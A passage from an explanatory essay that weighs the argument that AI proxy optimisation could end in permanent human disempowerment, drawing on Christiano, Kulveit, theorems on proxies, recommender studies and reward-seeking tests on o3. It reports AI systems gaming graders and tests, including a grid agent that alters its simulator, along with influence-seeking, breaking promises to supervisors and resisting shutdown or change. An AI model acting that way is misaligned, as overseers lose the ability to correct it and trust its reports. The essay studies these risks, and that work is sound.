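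Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that clicks are a proxy for purchases, which are too rare to train on easily. They report clicks, views and the number of advertisements created, but not how many of the model's claims were true. Advertisers have to approve each text before it runs, and American law forbids deceptive marketing, so a shop has some reason to correct a text that calls its plastic watch case "silicone". It has less reason to check the text closely once clicks increase. Meta could measure whether training made the claims less accurate by comparing advertisements the model wrote before and after training with the products they describe, as El and Zou did with their simulated shop.

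## The argument from these systems to a catastrophe

Meta could retrain its advertising model if it found that the model's claims had become less accurate. Some AI safety researchers expect this kind of correction to stop working once systems are much more capable and people depend on them for many more decisions. They argue that the process behind an engagement-ranked feed could end in catastrophe, with people permanently unable to steer their own future. The argument has five premises:

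1. Automated systems already optimise proxies, and this changes outcomes people care about.
2. A stronger optimiser pushes a proxy further past the point where it agrees with what people want.
3. Companies and governments will hand over more and more decisions to these systems.
4. People will fail to correct the systems, because the harm is slow, hard to measure or profitable to someone.
5. Eventually the loss becomes permanent.

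The conclusion follows only if all five premises are true. The rent and health cases are enough to establish the first. Someone who accepts it and gives each of the other four an 80% chance of being true, assuming the earlier ones are, should put the chance of catastrophe by this route at about 41%. At 50% each, the chance is about 6%. People who mostly agree about how today's systems behave can therefore disagree widely about the danger.

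### Measurable goals and influence-seeking programs

Paul Christiano, who helped develop the training of AI on human feedback, described two versions of the catastrophe in *What failure looks like* (2019). He begins with the difference between goals that are easy to measure and goals that are not. A campaign that wants to persuade Bob to vote for Alice can try many messages and keep the ones that work. It cannot learn by trial and error how to help Bob decide whether Alice would make the country better, because no quick measurement shows whether it succeeded. In the persuasion experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, for example, the researchers could train a model on how far people's opinions moved during a conversation, but they had no comparable record of whether those opinions became wiser.

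Christiano expects machine learning to widen this gap. A police force that optimised for fewer complaints and a greater sense of security would at first prevent crime. Later it would score better by hiding its failures and suppressing complaints. Officials could patch the measure until the systems became too complicated for people to follow. They would then have to leave the patching to other automated systems, which would also pursue something measurable. People might get richer throughout, so there may be no moment when everyone agrees that something has gone wrong. A country that slowed down alone would fall behind economically and militarily.

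The second version concerns programs that seek influence for themselves. Training tries a huge number of possible programs and keeps those that score well. A program that sought influence and understood its situation would also score well, because people come to rely on programs that perform well. Suppose 50 of 1,000 candidate programs seek influence, and the other 950 pursue the intended goal imperfectly. If a test passes all the influence-seekers and 60% of the rest, the influence-seekers' share rises from 5% to 8%. After five such tests, it is about 40%. Testing for good behaviour makes the problem worse in this example because only the influence-seekers always pass.

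The example assumes that training produces such programs. Christiano said he did not know how often it would. Many different goals would give a program a reason to seek influence, which suggests that such programs could be common. But training changes a program gradually, and the program might acquire roughly the right goal before it is sophisticated enough to benefit from seeking influence.

Christiano thought the final loss of control would probably come during a war, a natural disaster or a serious cyberattack. A few automated systems would fail, and their failure would put other systems in conditions unlike those they were trained in, so that they failed too. The stock market crash of 2010 was a small version of such a cascade. But the trading programs had no goals concerning what happened afterwards, and the market recovered within minutes. In Christiano's scenario, capable influence-seeking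 systems remain after the cascade, and people can't get rid of them.

### Losing influence without a hostile program

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes a route to the same result that needs no influence-seeking program. It argues that economies, cultures and states serve people both because people vote and choose what to buy, and because these institutions cannot run without human work and thought. The second reason is easy to overlook because it has always been there. A government, for example, needs taxpayers, officials and soldiers, and any of them can refuse to cooperate.

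Suppose a government gets 80% of its revenue from taxes on wages. A strike that stops half of all paid work costs it 40% of its revenue. If taxes on AI companies later supply 90% of the revenue and taxes on wages 10%, the same strike costs it 5%. Elections might continue, but the government would have less reason to fear the voters. People who no longer earned wages would also have less to spend, so companies would have less reason to make what they want. People's losses of political and economic influence could reinforce each other if companies used their economic power to obtain weaker regulation, and weaker regulation made them richer.

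This version of the argument fits the earlier cases better than one in which machines rebel. Tenants had no say in RealPage's objective and relied on courts and legislators to oppose it. Dutch parents relied on an ombudsman, journalists and members of parliament. Kulveit and colleagues worry that these institutions would also come to depend less on people.

*Why do we need social singularity?* (Jedlička, 2026) objects that scenarios like this one include only feedback that makes matters worse. In the past, people have organised against technologies they feared, and trends have reversed. People react to what they expect a technology to do as well as to what it has already done, so opposition could begin well before the machines are capable enough to take over. The bans on rent-setting software in several American cities and the resignation of the Dutch cabinet are reactions of this kind.

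The objection gives reason to think a smooth slide into powerlessness is less likely, but not that a good outcome is certain. Jedlička considers major social conflict possible, and argues that the most serious disruption may come from how people react to the prospect of advanced AI as well as from the AI itself. Christiano had also allowed for popular movements demanding reform, but doubted that they would be well directed. The bans and the resignation are evidence that opposition can force a response, but weaker evidence that the response fixes the problem, since the rent settlement still lets competing landlords use the same software.

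### What the theorems prove

Some mathematics supports the premise about stronger optimisers. In the model by Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, a person's utility U and a cost C both rise with every attribute the person values, and only states with C ≤ 0 are possible. The machine's proxy leaves out some of the attributes.

Their first result, that every ignored attribute ends at its lowest possible value (its floor), has a short proof. Suppose the machine has settled while an ignored attribute is still above its floor. It could lower that attribute slightly and use the freed resources to raise an attribute that the proxy counts. The proxy would rise, so it cannot have been at its maximum.

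An attribute can reach its floor without causing a disaster, so the second result needs a further condition. For every level of utility u, the set of states with C ≤ 0 and U ≥ u must be compact. Roughly, changing the world far enough in any one direction must lead to states that are either impossible or worse than u. If and only if this condition holds, optimisation drives utility down to any chosen level, provided that the floor of an ignored attribute is low enough.

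In *Against Proxy Optimization*, Neth accepts the first result but argues that compactness is the wrong condition for the second. In one of Neth's examples, people care about happiness x and beauty y, true utility is x + y, neither can go below zero, and resources limit them to 2ˣ + 2ʸ ≤ 20. A machine that maximises happiness alone ends at x ≈ 4.25 and y = 0, with a utility of about 4.25. That is a loss of 1.75 for a world that started with 3 of each, but a gain of 0.25 for one that started with 2 of each. The condition holds in both worlds, so it does not distinguish harmful optimisation from harmless. The condition also excludes any utility function with a limit to how bad things can get, although proxies can do damage under those too.

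Neth proposes a different condition, called Actual Balance, which holds when some ignored attribute is above its minimum today and every possible state in which it is at its minimum is worse than today. If it holds, the first result implies that optimising the proxy must eventually leave people worse off than they are now. The world that starts with 3 of each meets this condition, and the one that starts with 2 does not. The condition is also easier to apply to a real system. For a feed whose objective ignores accuracy, we would ask whether a feed with no accurate posts could be better than the present one, and most people would say it could not.

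Both versions describe the end point of optimisation, but not how soon it is reached. No feed has come close to that point, because users leave and companies change the objective. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, which Neth cites, provides more direct evidence that the pattern occurs in practice. In its experiments, quality measured by a more reliable standard rose and then fell as optimisation against a learned proxy continued.

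Marklund and colleagues calculate how much information a designer would have to give a very capable system to make a fixed objective safe, when that objective depends only on outcomes. Their first baseline is the value people get if the system acts without knowing anything, like an untrained robot that falls over and lies there, doing no good and little harm. The second is the value people get if a supremely capable system pursues a random objective, which would leave the world almost worthless. They define a catastrophe as an outcome whose value falls below some threshold between the two.

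Call the threshold v, and let ε be a number slightly above the value from a random objective. Let p be the chance that a capable system could bring about a particular outcome, taking the most attainable one and averaging over the environments it might face. A safe objective must then contain at least this many bits of information about what the designer values:

(1/p) × [v log₂(v/ε) + (1 − v) log₂((1 − v)/(1 − ε))]

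With v = 0.5 and ε = 0.001, the part in square brackets is about 4. If p is one in a million, the designer must supply at least 4 million bits, or half a megabyte, which any company could manage. Marklund and colleagues believe the real requirement is far greater. They suggest that describing one safe outcome for a program that maintains a company's software might take terabytes, and that the designer would need millions or billions of alternatives because most outcomes turn out to be unattainable. Their pessimism therefore depends as much on these estimates as on the theorem.

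The theorem also assumes that the values of different outcomes are independent, so a system that learns one blackout is bad learns nothing about another. This seems the most doubtful assumption in the proof. Marklund and colleagues relax it by grouping similar outcomes, and argue that the requirement stays large. But they still treat the groups as independent, while people's values have a good deal of structure that a system could learn.

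Marklund and colleagues illustrate the danger with a coding agent that runs an energy grid and is rewarded for fewer outages. Most outages are protective shutdowns, so the agent loosens the safety thresholds and alters the simulator to keep passing its tests, which an incompetent agent could not do. A second theorem shows that, with the right limit on its capability, a system with even a poor objective can do better than a system with no knowledge. The researchers leave open whether their results apply to systems that stop learning before release, as most do today, because such a system is not directly maximising anything while people use it.

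### Whether feeds learn to make people predictable

The theorems don't specify how a system would push the world towards a high score. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, claimed in *Human Compatible* (2019) that social media feeds already do this by changing their users. On this account, a program that maximises clicks learns what people like, but also learns to make them more predictable, because it can then show them posts they will reliably click on. Russell argued that people with extreme political views are more predictable, so the program moves users towards the extremes.

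Whether a program would learn to make users more partisan depends on how far into the future its objective counts clicks. Suppose a moderate user sees one post a day and clicks on 50% of mild posts and 40% of angry ones. After 20 days of angry posts, he becomes a committed partisan who clicks on 80% of angry posts.

| Days the objective counts | Clicks from mild posts | Clicks from angry posts |
|---|---|---|
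| 1 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| 20 | 10 | 8 |
| 30 | 15 | 16 |
| 100 | 50 | 72 |

A program that predicts only the next click always shows the user mild posts. Turning him into a partisan is worthwhile only if the program's objective adds up clicks over 27 days or more. But a program that predicts only the next click can still change people by accident. If the user had clicked on 60% of angry posts from the start, the program would have shown him those, and he would have become a partisan without any plan to make him one. This accidental influence is much more plausible than Russell's claim, and most of the evidence about feeds could support only this kind of influence.

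Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*, showed in simulation that programs meant to pursue only immediate reward can learn to sacrifice it for later reward. They trained groups of such programs, and at intervals an outer procedure replaced the worst performers with copies of the best. A program that gave up reward now to improve its later situation could outperform the others and be copied, and some programs learned to do this. In a toy model of content recommendation, strong versions of the outer procedure improved performance partly by changing the users. Regularly moving the programs to different users removed the advantage, because a program no longer benefited from the users it had changed.

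Companies do something similar when they test several versions of a feed for months and keep the one with the most activity. In the table, a company running a 100-day test would keep the version that showed angry posts, even if neither version optimised for anything beyond the next click.

*Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan, Russell and colleagues, 2022) tested recommenders designed to look far ahead on simulated users whose tastes changed with what they saw. Recommenders trained for long-term engagement had an incentive to shift users towards tastes that were easier to satisfy. Penalising recommenders for moving users' tastes away from how they would have changed anyway prevented much of this while keeping engagement. The researchers chose how the simulated users' tastes responded to posts, and real people may respond differently.

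Most public evidence suggests that deployed feeds optimise over short horizons. The formulas that Facebook and Twitter disclosed added up predicted reactions to individual posts. Google engineers reported in 2019 that reinforcement learning had increased viewing time on YouTube, but the reward covered only the hours after a recommendation. The measured effects also do not look much like Russell's prediction. Twitter's ranking in 2020 generally amplified extreme parties less than moderate ones, and the 2023 experiment on X found a change in opinions but not in affective polarisation.

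None of those studies measured whether users became easier to predict. A platform could test this by randomly assigning people to a ranked or a chronological feed for a year, then comparing how well the same model predicted each group's clicks on an identical set of posts. Until someone runs such a test, Russell's claim remains unproven for existing feeds, though it is a plausible warning about long-horizon training.

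### Correction, size and the companies' own goals

People notice bad proxies and fix them. Facebook cut the weight of angry reactions to zero, the manufacturer of the health score tested a better target, and Amsterdam abandoned a model that did not work. If correction continues to keep pace, the fourth premise is false.

Those corrections either took little effort or served the deployer's interest. Facebook was much less willing to make a wider fix that would have reduced engagement. RealPage's customers profited from higher rents, and change came through a lawsuit. The federal settlement came in 2025, although Calder-Wang and Kim's data for 2009 to 2017 were consistent with coordinated pricing. A delay of eight years or more did not make the harm irreversible in that market, but it would be a long time for a much more capable system to run uncorrected.

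Correction also depends on knowing that something is wrong. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that a person can reach the best possible state by repeatedly revising the proxy, if the machine leaves every attribute outside the current proxy unchanged. Neth replies that this requires measuring everything that matters, including the things that were too hard to measure before. Neth considers the more modest policy of stopping the machine whenever life seems to be getting worse sensible, but points out that harm may come late or have another cause, and that a capable AI system might not let people switch it off. None of the systems in the earlier cases resisted a change to its objective.

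A second objection is that the measured effects are small. Five alternative feeds together changed affective polarization by about 0.03 standard deviations, coordination added about 1.4% to rents, and eight weeks of covert argument moved opinion by the equivalent of about one percentage point. Defenders of the argument can reply that small shifts add up across millions of people, that short experiments miss slow effects, and that the argument concerns stronger systems than these.

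According to the last reply, present effects are small because present systems are weak. If so, they are not much evidence of what strong systems will do, and the argument must rely on theory or on trends in capability. One such trend is in persuasion. In Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments, the newer version of GPT-4o was more persuasive and less accurate than the older one. The second premise predicts this, but the two versions may have differed in many ways, and other models became more accurate when they imitated persuasive conversations.

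The earlier cases give the most support to the objection that companies choose the goals and algorithms only carry them out. Landlords wanted higher rents, Facebook wanted engagement, and the Dutch government wanted to recover money. Blaming the software can let the people responsible avoid explaining why they kept using it.

Christiano's argument does not require the software to be at fault. He concedes that the early stages would look much like corporate lobbying, or like employees who neglect their employer's interests. In Kulveit and colleagues' account, AI makes things worse by following existing bad incentives more effectively than people do. But the objection matters for policy, because laws and fines aimed at the company can work while the company controls the system. They would stop working if the owners lost control too. Christiano imagines investors whose advisers manipulate them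 into believing that their money has changed the world. Nothing like that happened in any of the earlier cases, where the owner could have changed or stopped the system.

### Whether training can give a system aims

Click-prediction models, pricing tables and risk scores have no aims and would not resist being deleted, so it would be a mistake to treat them as early versions of a machine that seeks power. The reply is that companies now train language models by reward across many tasks, which may teach them to pursue the reward itself.

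Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, tested this on OpenAI's model o3. The researchers, from OpenAI and the safety organisation Apollo Research, took versions from several stages of a training run that was meant to increase capability and included no safety training. They wanted to know whether each version would do what it believed was rewarded by its grader, the program that scores a model's answers.

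They made two copies of each version and trained them on invented news articles, textbooks and papers. According to the documents for the first copy, graders reward list comprehensions (a compact way to write a loop in the programming language Python), while users prefer ordinary loops. The documents for the second copy reversed the preferences. The "grader gap" is how often the first copy used list comprehensions when writing code, minus how often the second did, so rates of 80% and 30% would give a gap of 50 percentage points. A model that followed the users would have a negative gap, and one that ignored both groups would have a gap of zero.

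The test requires a conflict between grader and users. The companion paper, *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), explains that a model learning only that graders like list comprehensions might infer that users like them too, and write them to be helpful.

The grader gap tended to grow from early to late stages of training. When the documents set users against OpenAI's leadership or a fictional European regulation, with no grader involved, the gaps stayed near zero. Training had apparently made the model more responsive to graders specifically, rather than to authority in general. In another test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a forbidden tool that it needed for its task. What the model had learned about what graders reward strongly affected whether the late version kept the promise, but made little difference for the early version.

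The researchers also checked the method on models whose behaviour they knew. A version of the open model gpt-oss-120b that Redwood Research had trained to cheat for reward had an average gap of 86 points, compared with 33 for the unmodified model. Because the unmodified model's gap was also well above zero, how the gap changes during training is more informative than any single figure.

The result comes from one company's training run, and a first attempt to repeat it elsewhere did not find the effect. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) applied the method to Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning. This was a project for a training course, but its code and outputs are public, so others can investigate why the results differ.

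One possible reason is how varied the training was. A trick such as skipping difficult tests earns reward in only one kind of task, whereas working out what the grader will reward helps in all of them. If training covers ten kinds of task equally, it reinforces the trick in at most a tenth of cases, but it can reinforce the general strategy in all of them. *Physics of RL* uses a toy mathematical model to show that enough variety can make reward-seeking dominant even if it is very rare at the start. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (Teun van der Weij and colleagues, 3 December 2026) presents a more general framework for measuring the pressures in training that make a trait more common. Researchers can use it to test arguments like the one about variety. Olmo's training may have been less varied than o3's, but nobody has shown that this explains the difference.

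Reward-seeking is also easy to confuse with cheating, but *Alex Meinke's Shortform* (Meinke, 2026) separates the two. A program that steers a boat in circles to collect points in a racing game exploits a faulty score without any concept of a grader. A language model that decides not to cheat because a grader would probably catch it behaves well but is still seeking reward. The second case is more worrying for the argument because no ordinary test would reveal the reward-seeking.

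A model that seeks reward does not necessarily seek power, since it might care only about getting a high score. Højmark and colleagues' definition covers both models that value the grader's approval for its own sake and models that pursue it to protect some other goal, and their test cannot tell them apart. The evidence therefore gives limited support to Christiano's account of influence-seeking programs. It gives more support to the premise that correction will fail, because developers rely on tests to find faults, and a reward-seeking model has a reason to pass them whatever it would do elsewhere.

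At the Hinton Lectures in Toronto in November 2026, Christiano warned of "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years", Forbes Australia reported. He argued that models are rewarded in training for high scores instead of for helping people, and are learning to game the grading. His judgement deserves weight because he is an expert who has thought about the problem for many years. The experiments on reward-seeking are evidence for the mechanism he describes, but not for the three-year timeline.

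### How far the historical cases reach

The cases support the first premise well, though the effects were often modest. They also support part of the third, since they show that people can leave decisions to a system even when they have the authority to overrule it. Managers accepted most of RealPage's recommended rents, and doctors did little to correct the health score. But organisations also took decisions back, as Amsterdam did, and none of the cases involved giving a system control of an army or a whole economy.

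The evidence from these cases on the second premise is mixed. In none of them did anyone measure both the proxy and the real goal as a single system went from weak to strong optimisation. The hospital's problem was already in the insurance claims before any program optimised anything, and the program that sold futures in 2010 hardly optimised at all.

Correction fails permanently only if something prevents people from trying again. *Clarifying “What failure looks like”* (Clarke, 2020) points out that Christiano's first scenario does not include human extinction, so it is an existential catastrophe only if people get stuck in it. Clarke lists five things that could trap them: anyone who stops using the systems loses out to competitors, people who profit from the systems influence the regulators, it is unclear whether life is getting better or worse, society comes to depend on the systems,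 and the systems resist being changed.

The first three obstacles to correction are familiar. Competition kept Spanish parties attacking their opponents on Facebook. Clarke notes that Facebook spent $17 million on lobbying in 2019, when American regulators were considering new rules. RealPage's software probably lowered rents in the 2009 recession and raised them later, so even its effect on tenants was not always bad. All three obstacles slow correction, but people overcame them at least partly in several of the cases.

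A delay could become permanent if people depend on a system or if the system resists being replaced. Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher, commented on Clarke's essay that these are the two main reasons to expect a permanent loss. The cases contain almost no evidence of either. Amsterdam's caseworkers carried on without Smart Check, and no pricing program tried to stop its owner from replacing it.

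Clarke takes examples from older history. Farming arguably made most people's lives worse, but those who adopted it produced more food and lost the skills they would have needed to go back. In New Zealand, each Māori chief needed guns because rival chiefs had them, and trade with the British at first made the Māori better off. The British later turned to manipulation, confiscation and war. These examples show that a series of sensible choices can end in a loss that people cannot reverse. But the British had aims of their own and the means to pursue them, and the dispute is over whether AI systems will have either.
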